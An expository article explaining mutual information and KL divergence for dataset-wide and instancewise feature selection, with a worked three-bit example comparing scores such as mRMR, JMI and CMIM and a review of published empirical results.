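# Selecting features and explaining predictions with mutual information and the dual form of Kullback-Leibler divergence

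## Mutual information, Kullback-Leibler divergence and the two tasks they serve

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 as part of his theory of communication. Machine learning researchers have since used it to find which of the many measurements describing a patient, a document or a loan applicant are relevant to an outcome of interest. These measurements are called features. Gene-expression datasets can easily hold more than 10,000 features, as Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) point out in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, and many of these are irrelevant to the outcome or duplicate one another.

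An early criterion for selecting features, used by Lewis in 1992, scores each feature by its mutual information with the outcome. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses mutual information to identify the features behind a model's individual predictions. A dual form of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, from probability theory, turns the calculation of mutual information into an optimisation that a neural network can carry out.

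### Entropy, divergence and information

Suppose an outcome $Y$ takes the value $y$ with probability $p(y)$. Its entropy is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Entropy is zero when one value is certain and greatest when all values are equally likely. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats, with one bit equal to 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

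Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once another variable $X$ is known:

$$H(Y\mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y\mid X=x).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ never exceeds $H(Y)$, but it is an average over the values of $X$, and a particular observation can leave someone less sure than before. For example, a doctor who is nearly certain that a patient doesn't have a rare disease may, after a positive result from an unreliable test, think the chance is even.

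KL divergence compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same values. It is the expected log ratio of their probabilities, with the expectation taken under $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions agree. It becomes infinite if $P$ gives some chance to a value that $Q$ rules out. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the divergence, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. For example, it is 0.531 bits when $P$ is the 90% coin and $Q$ is a fair coin, but 0.737 bits when the coins are swapped.

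Mutual information is a KL divergence with a particular pair of distributions put in. One is the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. The other is the product of their separate distributions, which describes a world where $X$ and $Y$ keep their usual frequencies but have nothing to do with each other:

$$I(X;Y) = D\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)p(y)\big) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y)-H(Y\mid X).$$

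Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (Vergara and Estévez, 2015) gives two reasons to use it for judging features. It detects any kind of relation, including nonlinear ones, and it stays the same when someone rescales a feature or transforms it in some other smooth and reversible way. For continuous variables, integrals replace the sums. It is then safer to define mutual information as a divergence than through entropies, because the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative and changes with the unit of measurement.

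Mutual information is also symmetric, $I(X;Y)=I(Y;X)$, so it cannot distinguish a cause from an effect. For example, a symptom can carry as much information about a disease as the infection that caused the disease.

The remaining definition concerns what one variable adds to another. Conditional mutual information is the information that $X$ and $Y$ still share once a third variable $Z$ is known:

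$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(Y\mid Z)-H(Y\mid X,Z).$$

It can be larger or smaller than $I(X;Y)$. The chain rule uses it to build up the information in several features one at a time:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y\mid X_1),$$

and so on for as many features as one likes, in any order. Brown and colleagues apply the rule to a split of all the features $X$ into a selected set $X_S$ and the rest, $X_R$:

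$$I(X;Y) = I(X_S;Y) + I(X_R;Y\mid X_S).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on which features are selected, so keeping the most informative set is the same problem as discarding the set that would add the least information to it. Since no term can be negative, an extra feature never makes the selected set less informative. Selection methods therefore need a limit on the number of features or a penalty for each one, because otherwise keeping every feature is always an optimal solution.

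### An example with three bits

A small example from Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, makes these quantities concrete. The input consists of three independent fair bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The outcome $y$ follows one of the first two, and $c$ decides which:

$$y = \begin{cases} a \text{ with probability } 0.9, \text{ otherwise } 1-a, & \text{if } c=1,\\ b \text{ with probability } 0.9, \text{ otherwise } 1-b, & \text{if } c=0.\end{cases}$$

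Puli and colleagues call an input like $c$ a control-flow input. They give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, a heart scan helps predict whether the patient will die, but if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful.

By symmetry $y$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Half the time $c=1$, and $y$ matches $a$ with probability 0.9. Otherwise $y$ depends on $b$ and matches $a$ with probability 0.5. The overall match rate is therefore 0.7. A 70:30 outcome has an entropy of 0.881 bits, so $a$ alone carries 0.119 bits of information about $y$, and so does $b$. $c$ alone carries none, because it identifies the bit that matters but not its value, which leaves $y$ equally likely to be 0 or 1.

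Given $a$ and $c$, the odds for $y$ are 90:10 when $c=1$ and 50:50 when $c=0$. The average uncertainty is $(0.469+1)/2 = 0.734$ bits, which leaves 0.266 bits of information. The pair $a$, $b$ gives the same amount, because $y$ takes their shared value with probability 0.9 when they agree, regardless of $c$, and is 50:50 when they disagree.

| Known bits | Uncertainty left in $y$ (bits) | Information about $y$ (bits) | Accuracy of the best guess |
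|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.000 | 0 | 50% |
| $c$ | 1.000 | 0 | 50% |
| $a$, or $b$ | 0.881 | 0.119 | 70% |
| any two | 0.734 | 0.266 | 70% |
| all three | 0.469 | 0.531 | 90% |

Adding $c$ to $a$ more than doubles the information but leaves the guesser's accuracy at 70%. The second bit helps the guesser know when to be confident. With both bits, the guess is 90% reliable on half the inputs and 50% reliable on the rest, whereas with $a$ alone every guess is 70% reliable.

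The chain rule shows that the information $c$ adds depends on which other features are already known. Alone, $c$ provides 0 bits. It adds 0.147 bits once $a$ is known, and 0.266 bits, half of the total information, once both $a$ and $b$ are known. A method that scored $a$, $b$ and $c$ separately would therefore discard $c$ first.

Vergara and Estévez give an example in which the opposite also happens. Their outcome is 1 if $x_1$ is 1 or if exactly one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 1, and a fourth feature, $x_4$, is a copy of $x_1$. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent fair bits, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are complementary, since they carry no information about the outcome separately but 0.311 bits together. Each of $x_1$ and $x_4$ carries 0.311 bits, but one of them is redundant, so together they still carry only 0.311. A ranking by individual scores puts $x_1$ and its copy at the top and the complementary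 pair at the bottom, and much of the later work on scoring criteria tries to fix this.

### One subset for a dataset, or one for each prediction

The older task is to choose a single subset of features and use it for every case. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, list its aims as better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process that generated the data. A hospital faces this task when it decides which five blood tests to order for every patient. *An explainable approach to fake news detection using PSO and mutual information* addresses the same task, which it frames as a search for the smallest set of components that still identifies the label.

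In the three-bit example, with a fixed limit of two features, any two provide 0.266 bits. Someone who selects $a$ and $c$ has the information they need when $c=1$ but has to guess when $c=0$.

Instancewise feature selection lets the subset change from one input to the next. A rule can show $a$ and $c$ when $c=1$, and $b$ and $c$ when $c=0$. Each explanation still contains two bits, but the reader can always predict $y$ with 90% accuracy, and the explanation provides the full 0.531 bits of information about $y$. The choice of subset adds no information beyond the values shown, because $c$ is always shown and determines the choice.

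Chen, Song and colleagues write the task as the maximisation of $I(X_S;Y)$ over rules that assign a subset $S$ of $k$ features to each input. It looks like the dataset-wide problem, with the difference that $S$ now depends on $X$. The objective is still an average over inputs, and one can see what is being averaged by rewriting mutual information as

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_x p(x)\,D\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

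Each input contributes the divergence between the prediction made with it and the prediction made without it. In the example, every input moves the odds from 50:50 to 90:10, the same comparison as the two coins above, so each contributes 0.531 bits.

An explanation of a single prediction can be a set of scores instead of a subset of features. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting one prediction into contributions from each feature, typically a list of real numbers. Scores are easy to turn into subsets. Chen, Song and colleagues train a network that gives every feature a weight, then keep the $k$ features with the largest weights. Puli and colleagues treat any score ranking with a cut-off as a method of selecting subsets.

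### Explaining the data or explaining a model

All the formulas so far need a joint distribution of features and outcome, but they apply regardless of where the outcome comes from. It can be observed in the world, such as whether a patient recovered, or it can come from a model that assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes for each input. Puli and colleagues, who complain that the literature often blends the two cases, write the second as $F(x)\,p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $F$ is the distribution of inputs and $p_\theta$ is the model's output distribution. In practice, one keeps the inputs, replaces each recorded label with a draw from the model's probabilities, and runs the same calculation. Chen, Song and colleagues do the equivalent using the model's probabilities directly, so their training needs no recorded labels.

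If a model has learned the three-bit rule exactly, the two explanations are the same. But a cruder model might depend on $a$ alone and give a probability of 0.7 to $y=a$. Then $a$ carries 0.119 bits about the model's output, while $b$ and $c$ carry none, alone or in combination. This describes the model correctly but would be badly wrong as a description of the world, where $b$ and $c$ together could add another 0.412 bits.

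The right explanation depends on its purpose. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a refused loan applicant, who wants to know what led the bank's model to its decision, with a cancer biologist, who uses a model only to find the genes that matter. The paper compares two versions of the Shapley value, a score that averages what a feature adds to the model's output over every order in which the features could be added. The observational version fills in missing features with values that fit the known ones, while the interventional version fills them in without regard to the known ones.

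In a test on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, each applicant's features were set to their average one at a time, in the order each ranking gave. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more than the observational one. This was largely expected, because for a linear model the interventional score equals the change that such a replacement produces. The gene experiment is a fairer comparison. It used real expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of those 40. The model was a sparse regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and the observational scores gave the dropped genes some credit.

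This contrast differs from the one Puli and colleagues draw, though the names are nearly the same. Both Shapley versions explain a model's output, but they differ in whether they count correlations between the inputs. Mutual information does count them, even when the outcomes come from the model. If we add a fourth bit $d$, always equal to $a$, to the crude model's inputs and leave the model unchanged, $d$ carries 0.119 bits about the model's output even though the model does not use it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect with observational Shapley values on American health survey data, where body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not include it as an input.

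Conditional information is the same whether the model depends on $a$ or on its copy $d$, because neither adds anything once the other is given. To find out which one the model uses, someone needs access to the model and has to run it on inputs where $a$ and $d$ differ, which the data do not contain. Without that access, an explanation can only be true to the data rather than to the model. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes a method for this case, which estimates feature importance from the data and a model's recorded predictions.

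## Choosing features for a whole dataset with mutual-information scores

Most methods that use mutual information to choose one subset of features for a whole dataset add features one at a time. They estimate how informative each candidate feature is, add the best one to the selected set, score the remaining candidates again, and stop at a fixed number of features or when no candidate adds enough information. They differ mainly in the score. Brown and colleagues list 17 scores published between 1992 and 2011, most of them designed by hand. Many of these scores approximate the conditional mutual information between a candidate and the outcome given the features already selected.

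These are filter methods, which choose the features before anyone trains a predictor. Wrapper methods train a predictor on each candidate subset and keep the subset that predicts best, while embedded methods choose features during training, as a sparse regression does. Filters usually need the least computation and are the least prone to overfitting, but they don't account for what the eventual predictor can do with the features.

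### Estimating, searching and stopping

When the features and the outcome take only a few values, frequencies can stand in for probabilities. If $\hat p$ is the fraction of the $N$ examples that have the given values, the estimate is

$$\hat I(X;Y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\hat p(x_i,y_i)}{\hat p(x_i)\,\hat p(y_i)}.$$

Continuous features need binning, and the survey *Feature Selection* (2016) describes this family of methods as limited to discrete data. Brown and colleagues mostly use five bins of equal width. Binning discards differences within a bin, and one extreme value can stretch the range so far that nearly every example lands in the same bin. Narrower bins keep more detail but leave fewer examples in each. Small counts also tend to produce mutual-information estimates above zero for features unrelated to the outcome, and this overestimate is larger for features with many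 distinct values. Some later methods, such as *MINERVA* (2025), avoid bins by using a neural estimate.

An exact search would compare all $2^m$ subsets of $m$ features, which is more than a billion subsets for 30 features. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always finds the best subset. Finding the best 10 features out of 5,000 by brute force would mean comparing about $2.7\times10^{30}$ subsets. Forward selection, which starts with no features and adds the best candidate at each step, needs only 49,955 scores for the same task. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes the least informative one at each step.

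Both searches are greedy, and neither can undo an earlier choice. Forward selection fails on the example from Vergara and Estévez in which $x_4$ is a copy of $x_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ are informative only together. The search first picks $x_1$ or $x_4$, and then no other feature adds information on its own. If it stops when the best score is zero, it ends with 0.311 of the 0.811 bits available. Backward elimination drops either $x_1$ or $x_4$ and then stops with all 0.811 bits, because removing any remaining feature would lose half a bit. Some searches alternate between the two directions, for example by adding several features and then removing the worst few.

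However, backward elimination has to estimate what a feature adds to nearly all the others, and there are too few examples to estimate this from counts. Forward selection develops the same problem as the selected set grows. The natural score for a candidate $X_k$ is $I(X_k;Y\mid X_S)$, where $X_S$ is the selected set. With ten selected features, five bins per feature and two classes, the table of counts for this score has about 98 million cells. Once every example has a different combination of values for the selected features, the counts make the outcome look fully determined, and every remaining candidate scores zero. A score that uses only two features at a time needs a table of 50 cells, and most published scores are designed to need only tables this small.

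### The likelihood behind the scores

Brown and colleagues derive the conditional score from a standard statistical objective. Suppose a model gives the outcome a probability $q(y\mid x_S)$ based on the selected features $x_S$. Training usually maximises $\ell$, the average log probability of the recorded outcomes, which is the same as minimising $-\ell$. For a single example, multiplying and dividing by the true probabilities gives

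$$-\log q(y\mid x_S) = \log\frac{p(y\mid x_S)}{q(y\mid x_S)} + \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_S)} - \log p(y\mid x).$$

As the number of examples grows, the average approaches

$$-\ell \;\to\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x_S)}{q(y\mid x_S)}\right] + I(X_R;Y\mid X_S) + H(Y\mid X),$$

where $X_R$ contains the discarded features. The first term measures the model's misfit, that is, how far its predictions are from the best possible ones given the selected features. The second is the information lost with the discarded features. The third is the uncertainty that remains even when all the features are known, so no choice of features or model can reduce it.

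In the three-bit example, suppose a model receives only $a$ and $c$, ignores $c$, and always gives $y=a$ a probability of 0.7. Its average loss is 0.881 bits, of which 0.147 come from the model's misfit, 0.266 from discarding $b$, and 0.469 from noise in the outcome. A better model could eliminate the 0.147 bits, but eliminating the 0.266 bits would require a different choice of features.

The middle term has an older history. Koller and Sahami proposed in 1996 that a good subset should keep the distribution of the outcome close to what it is given all the features, and they measured the gap as

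$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_S)}\right].$$

This is the KL divergence between the two predictions, averaged over inputs. It is also the conditional mutual information. If we write $x$ as $(x_S,x_R)$ and multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(x_R\mid x_S)$, the numerator becomes $p(x_R,y\mid x_S)$ and the denominator becomes $p(x_R\mid x_S)\,p(y\mid x_S)$, which gives the ratio in the definition of $I(X_R;Y\mid X_S)$. Koller and Sahami chose their criterion because it seemed sensible, but it also follows from maximising likelihood.

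By the chain rule, adding the feature with the largest $I(X_k;Y\mid X_S)$ at each forward step reduces the middle term as much as any single feature can. The search therefore maximises likelihood greedily, assuming that we can choose the features before fitting the model, which Brown and colleagues call the filter assumption. *Information theoretic feature selection in multi-label data through composite likelihood* extends similar reasoning to examples with several labels, and *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection* (2018) argues that methods for finding causal features share the same objective.

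If the middle term is zero, the discarded features are independent of the outcome once the selected ones are known. The selected features are then a Markov blanket of the outcome. *Efficient Approximate Solutions to Mutual Information Based Global Feature Selection* (2017) states the equivalent condition that $p(y\mid x_S)=p(y\mid x)$ exactly when $I(X_S;Y)=I(X;Y)$. Koller and Sahami used blankets to remove features one at a time. They discard a feature if some set of other features contains all the information it gives about both the outcome and the remaining features, and they prove that a feature discarded this way never becomes necessary later. The time needed to find an exact blanket grows exponentially with the blanket's size, so in practice their method checks only a few features that correlate strongly with the one in question. Faster algorithms exist, but according to Vergara and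 Estévez they cannot handle features that are informative only in combination, such as $x_2$ and $x_3$ above.

Kohavi and John's 1997 definitions of relevance also fit this framework. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information when all the others are known, weakly relevant if it adds information only when some smaller set is known, and irrelevant if it never adds any. In the three-bit example, all three features are strongly relevant. In the example with a copy, neither $x_1$ nor $x_4$ is strongly relevant, because each makes the other unnecessary. Keeping only the strongly relevant features would discard both and lose information.

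### Relevance, redundancy and complementarity

The conditional score can be split into three parts:

$$I(X_k;Y\mid X_S) = I(X_k;Y) - I(X_k;X_S) + I(X_k;X_S\mid Y).$$

The first part is the candidate's relevance, the information it carries about the outcome by itself. The second is its redundancy, the information it shares with the selected features. The third is the information it shares with them once the outcome is known, which Vergara and Estévez call complementarity and Brown and colleagues call conditional redundancy. This third part is added to the score, so a candidate that correlates with the selected features can still be worth adding if the correlation within each class is strong enough.

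The last two parts still involve the whole selected set. To break them into pairs, Brown and colleagues assume that the selected features are independent of one another given the candidate, and also given the candidate and the outcome together. After dropping terms that are the same for every candidate, they obtain a general form with two weights:

$$J(X_k) = I(X_k;Y) - \beta\sum_{j\in S} I(X_k;X_j) + \gamma\sum_{j\in S} I(X_k;X_j\mid Y).$$

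Five of the best-known scores fit this form, with $s$ standing for the number of features already selected:

| Score | Formula | Redundancy weight $\beta$ | Conditional-redundancy weight $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIM (mutual information maximisation) | $I(X_k;Y)$ | 0 | 0 |
| MIFS (mutual information feature selection) | $I(X_k;Y)-\beta\sum_j I(X_k;X_j)$ | set by the user | 0 |
| mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) | $I(X_k;Y)-\frac{1}{s}\sum_j I(X_k;X_j)$ | $1/s$ | 0 |
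| JMI (joint mutual information) | $\sum_j I(X_k,X_j;Y)$ | $1/s$ | $1/s$ |
| CIFE (conditional infomax feature extraction) | $I(X_k;Y)-\sum_j I(X_k;X_j)+\sum_j I(X_k;X_j\mid Y)$ | 1 | 1 |
| CMIM (conditional mutual information maximisation) | $\min_j I(X_k;Y\mid X_j)$ | does not fit | does not fit |

CIFE, which Lin and Tang proposed in 2006, needs only the assumption that leads to the general form. MIFS, which Battiti proposed in 1994, adds the assumption that any two features are independent within each class, which makes the third part zero. MIM, the plain ranking that Lewis used in 1992, also assumes that any two features are independent overall. A weight between 0 and 1 corresponds to partial belief in independence. For mRMR and JMI, the belief in independence gets stronger as the selected set grows, because both scores divide by $s$.

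Brown and colleagues show that mRMR leaves out the third part of the full conditional score, so the two are not equivalent, contrary to what Peng and colleagues claimed when they introduced mRMR in 2005. mRMR is still popular. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) uses it to pick a small set of benchmark items from which to predict a result on the full benchmark.

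The chain rule connects the formula for JMI, which Yang and Moody proposed in 1999, to the general form. Each term equals $I(X_j;Y)+I(X_k;Y\mid X_j)$, and $I(X_j;Y)$ is the same for every candidate $X_k$. Ranking by JMI is therefore the same as ranking by the average of $I(X_k;Y\mid X_j)$ over the selected features $X_j$. Fleuret's CMIM, from 2004, uses the minimum of these quantities instead of the average.

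Taking the average and taking the minimum can give duplicate features different scores. Suppose the three-bit example includes a copy of $a$, and that $a$ and $b$ are already selected. The copy adds no information, and CMIM, which takes the minimum, gives it a score of zero. JMI averages the copy's values of zero when paired with $a$ and 0.147 when paired with $b$, so the copy still scores 0.073 bits. *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) accordingly describes CMIM as the more conservative of the two.

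Vergara and Estévez derive JMI differently. They expand $I(X_k;X_S)$ with the chain rule once for each selected feature, average the results, and drop the terms that involve more than one selected feature. This gives the weight $1/s$ directly, whereas the earlier derivation gives weights of 1. Replacing the average with a minimum in a variant of this argument gives CMIM, but nothing in the derivation justifies that replacement.

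### The scores on the three-bit example

Suppose a forward search on the three-bit example has already selected $a$. Adding either $b$ or $c$ would raise the total information from 0.119 to 0.266 bits, so a good score should rate them equally. The last column of the table gives the score of $c$ after the search has also selected $b$.

| Score (bits) | $b$, after $a$ | $c$, after $a$ | $c$, after $a$ and $b$ |
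|---|---|---|---|
| MIM, MIFS, mRMR | 0.119 | 0 | 0 |
| JMI, as a sum over pairs | 0.266 | 0.266 | 0.531 |
| JMI, in the general form | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| CIFE | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.294 |
| CMIM | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Conditional mutual information | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.266 |

The three bits are independent, so the redundancy terms are zero and mRMR reduces to MIM. It ranks $b$ above $c$ because $b$ carries 0.119 bits by itself and $c$ carries none. It leaves out the third part of the split, which measures how dependent two features are once $y$ is known. Although $a$ and $c$ are independent overall, they become dependent given $y$. The probability that $c$ is 1 is 0.64 when $y$ matches $a$ and 0.17 when it does not. This dependence contributes 0.147 bits, which is all the information $c$ adds to $a$. For $b$, the same term contributes 0.028 bits on top of its individual 0.119.

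After $a$ is selected, JMI and the conditional score differ by 0.119 bits, which is the information in $a$. This difference does not affect the ranking. With two features selected, CIFE scores $c$ at 0.294 bits, above the true 0.266, even though its independence assumption holds in this example. The extra 0.028 bits come from a term that the derivation drops because it is the same for every candidate. Dropping the term cannot change which feature the search picks next, but it makes the CIFE score unreliable for deciding when to stop.

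The last column shows a more serious problem for mRMR. At that point $c$ would add half the information in the data, but its score is zero. If the dataset also contained irrelevant features, small-sample errors would give some of them scores slightly above zero, and the search would select those before $c$.

### Accuracy and stability on real data

Brown and colleagues compared nine scores on 15 public datasets with 13 to 256 features and 32 to 6,435 examples. Besides the six above, they tested two non-linear variants, ICAP and DISR, and a score with $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=1$ that nobody had proposed before. They chose features by forward selection, then predicted each example's class with a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the three most similar examples. They picked this classifier because it makes few assumptions that could obscure those of the scores.

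They also measured stability, that is, whether a method selects the same features when the data change slightly. For each dataset they drew 50 bootstrap samples, which are random samples with replacement, selected features on each, and compared the resulting sets with an index from Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. For two sets of $k$ features that share $r$ of them, out of $n$ in total, the index is

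$$C = \frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)}.$$

The index equals 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. Because it corrects for chance, its value depends on how many features there are to choose from. If two sets of ten features have eight in common, the index is 0.80 when the features are chosen out of 12,000. With only 12, it is −0.2, because any two sets of ten must share at least eight.

MIM was the most stable score, followed by JMI. JMI was the most accurate, with an average rank of 2.6 out of nine, ahead of mRMR at 3.6 and DISR, a normalised version of JMI, at 3.7. JMI also had the best combination of accuracy and stability. However, at the 99% confidence level, JMI was significantly better than only MIFS and the previously untried score.

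The scores that performed poorly tended not to divide the redundancy terms by the number of features already selected. Relevance has a fixed upper limit, but the sum of redundancies keeps growing as features are added. By the tenth step, MIFS subtracts nine redundancy terms from one relevance term, so it chooses features mainly because they differ from the ones already selected. In tests with only 20 to 140 training examples, the scores that keep the relevance and redundancy terms in balance again did better than the rest.

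The scores' results differed more on two datasets from a 2003 feature selection competition. GISETTE is a handwriting recognition task with 5,000 features and 6,000 training examples. MADELON is an artificial dataset with 500 features and 2,000 training examples, designed so that features have to be judged jointly. Both include decoy features that carry no information. The errors below are averages of the error rates in the two classes.

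| Score | Average accuracy rank, 15 datasets | Error on GISETTE | Error on MADELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI | 2.6 | 3.51% | 9.50% |
| mRMR | 3.6 | 2.94% | 35.83% |
| CMIM | 4.5 | 2.86% | 11.83% |
| MIM | 5.4 | 4.18% | 10.78% |
| CIFE | 5.9 | 6.85% | 9.50% |
| MIFS | 6.5 | 42.00% | 46.06% |
| Conditional mutual information | not tested | 8.06% | 21.39% |

On MADELON, 82% of the features that mRMR selected were decoys. MIM also ignores interactions but did far better, so mRMR's poor result seems to come from subtracting redundancy without adding the conditional term back. JMI and CIFE, which include both terms, had slightly lower error than the 10% that the same classifier achieved with the ideal features in the organisers' test.

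The last row shows the drawback of estimating the exact quantity. On GISETTE, the conditional score could no longer distinguish between the remaining candidates after 13 features, and a fifth of the features it used were decoys. Although it is the right score in theory, it did worse than a simple ranking when estimated from 6,000 examples.

Brown and colleagues recommend JMI because it includes the conditional term, keeps that term and redundancy in proportion to relevance, and needs only pairs of features. CMIM and DISR have the same properties, but JMI had the better balance of accuracy and stability. They suggest MIM as a first step when data are extremely scarce, and CMIM when speed matters, because it has a fast exact implementation. The case for JMI is reasonable but not overwhelming, since it is based on one classifier and mostly small datasets, and both CMIM and mRMR beat it on GISETTE.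 The results were even less clear on five biomedical datasets with 60 to 96 examples each. On the leukaemia data, for example, the best and worst scores differed by only three misclassified examples.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

Conditional mutual information lumps together two ways in which a feature can be useful. Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021), in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, separate them using partial information decomposition, a framework that Williams and Beer introduced in 2010. It divides what two features reveal about an outcome into information unique to each, information both provide, and synergy, which is available only from the two together:

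$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y) &= \text{unique}_1 + \text{shared},\\ I(X_2;Y) &= \text{unique}_2 + \text{shared},\\ I(X_1;Y\mid X_2) &= \text{unique}_1 + \text{synergy}. \end{aligned}$$

A single-feature score therefore counts shared information, which the selected features may already provide, and leaves out synergy. The conditional score includes synergy and excludes the shared information. Wollstadt and colleagues conclude that the conditional score is better for a forward search, provided the data allow a reliable estimate.

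The equations have four unknowns but only three independent constraints, so solving them requires an additional definition. Wollstadt and colleagues use a 2014 definition by Bertschinger and colleagues, under which a feature's unique information depends only on how each feature separately relates to the outcome. In the three-bit example, $a$ and $b$ relate to $y$ in the same way, so neither has any unique information. They share 0.119 bits and have 0.147 bits of synergy. For $a$ and $c$, the synergy is also 0.147 bits, but the other 0.119 bits are unique to $a$. Two features can thus be redundant with respect to an outcome even when they are independent of each other. Measuring their dependence cannot detect this redundancy, because $I(a;b)=0$.

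The choice of definition is still open. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) cites alternative measures published between 2018 and 2025 and a 2026 review of their properties. The argument for the conditional score does not depend on this choice, because it uses only the equations above. The number of parts grows quickly with the number of features, from 4 for two features to 7,579 for five, so Wollstadt and colleagues always treat the selected set as a single variable.

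They object to the pairwise scores because dependence between two features is a poor measure of redundancy. In one of their tests, two features have a correlation of 0.89 within each class. The second has the same distribution in both classes, so it is useless by itself, but it tracks the noise in the first. Subtracting a fifth of it from the first feature reduces the variance within each class from 0.1 to 0.02 and makes the classes much easier to separate. This is a problem for MIFS and mRMR, which penalise the dependence but don't account for its benefit. It is less of a problem for JMI, whose two terms add up to the exact conditional information for each pair, though JMI misses interactions among three or more features.

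Wollstadt and colleagues also replace the fixed number of features with a statistical test. They shuffle the data to break any link between a candidate feature and the outcome, estimate the information again, and repeat this many times. The search adds the feature only if its real score is significantly higher than the scores from shuffled data, and afterwards it removes any selected feature that no longer contributes significantly.

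In simulations with 1,000 samples and nine or ten candidate features, the results depended strongly on the problem. On a model with seven true features and two redundant ones, the conditional score found 99.6% of the true features and the single-feature score found 54.7%. On a standard regression benchmark by Friedman, the conditional score found 100% and the single-feature score 81%. On a second Friedman benchmark, the single-feature score found slightly more, 56.8% against 50.5%, although the two features that the conditional score usually chose gave better predictions than any other subset. On a third, where nearly all the information was synergistic, both scores found less than 4%. A forward search cannot get started on such a problem, for the same reason that it misses $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the example with a copy. The experiments did not include JMI or mRMR, so they do not show how much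 the full conditional score improves on a good pairwise one.

### From lost information to prediction error

Losing a tenth of a bit is hard to interpret without knowing what it does to predictions. For classification, Vergara and Estévez give bounds on the error rate $e$ of the best possible classifier. With $m$ classes and information in bits,

$$1-\frac{I(X_S;Y)+1}{\log_2 m} \;\le\; e \;\le\; \tfrac12 H(Y\mid X_S).$$

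With two classes, the lower bound is never above zero, so it doesn't constrain the error. The upper bound falls as information rises, but the actual error may not. In the three-bit example, adding $c$ to $a$ lowers the upper bound from 44% to 37%, but the best classifier still misclassifies 30% of inputs.

Beraha, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Selection via Mutual Information*, derive a bound for predicting a number. If the outcome always lies between $-B$ and $B$, the smallest possible mean squared error after discarding the features $X_R$ is at most

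$$\sigma^2 + 2B^2\, I(X_R;Y\mid X_S),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the smallest error achievable with all the features and the information is in nats. The proof starts from the fact that the best prediction is the outcome's conditional mean. Discarding features raises the squared error by the average squared change in that mean. The change is at most $B$ times the total absolute difference between the two conditional distributions, and Pinsker's inequality limits the square of that difference to twice their KL divergence. Averaged over inputs, the divergence is the conditional mutual information.

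The bound can be fairly tight. In the three-bit example, coding the outcome as $-\tfrac12$ or $\tfrac12$ gives $B=\tfrac12$. The error with all three bits is 0.09. Discarding $c$ loses 0.184 nats, so the error can rise to at most 0.182, and it actually rises to 0.17.

Beraha and colleagues turn the bound into a stopping rule. The user sets a tolerable error, and the search stops before the lost information could raise the error above that level. By the chain rule, the information lost in backward elimination is the sum of the losses at each step. The guarantee requires accurate estimates of conditional information and covers only an ideal predictor. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of $Z$ and $e^Z$. Each feature determines the other, so discarding either loses no information. A linear model still needs both, because it cannot compute one from the other. Beraha and colleagues therefore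 give a separate bound for linear models, based on how well a linear combination of the remaining features predicts each discarded one.

### Recent comparisons

The papers that introduced these scores offered little evidence that the scores worked better than the alternatives. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) examined 28 studies of filter methods from 1994 to 2025. On average, new methods beat every baseline on 78% of the datasets reported. The MIFS paper compared its method with two baselines on two datasets, and the 2005 mRMR paper compared its method with one baseline on four datasets. Both papers reported that the new method won on every dataset.

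Studies from before 2010 had an average win rate of 100%, with 3.4 datasets and 2.6 baselines per study. Those from the 2020s averaged 68.5%, with 11 datasets and 7.7 baselines. The numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explained a third of the variation in win rates. Ebiele and colleagues counted each study's most favourable configuration, so the percentages reflect what the papers reported, not how good the methods are. Even so, the pattern suggests that many of the early wins were partly due to easy comparisons.

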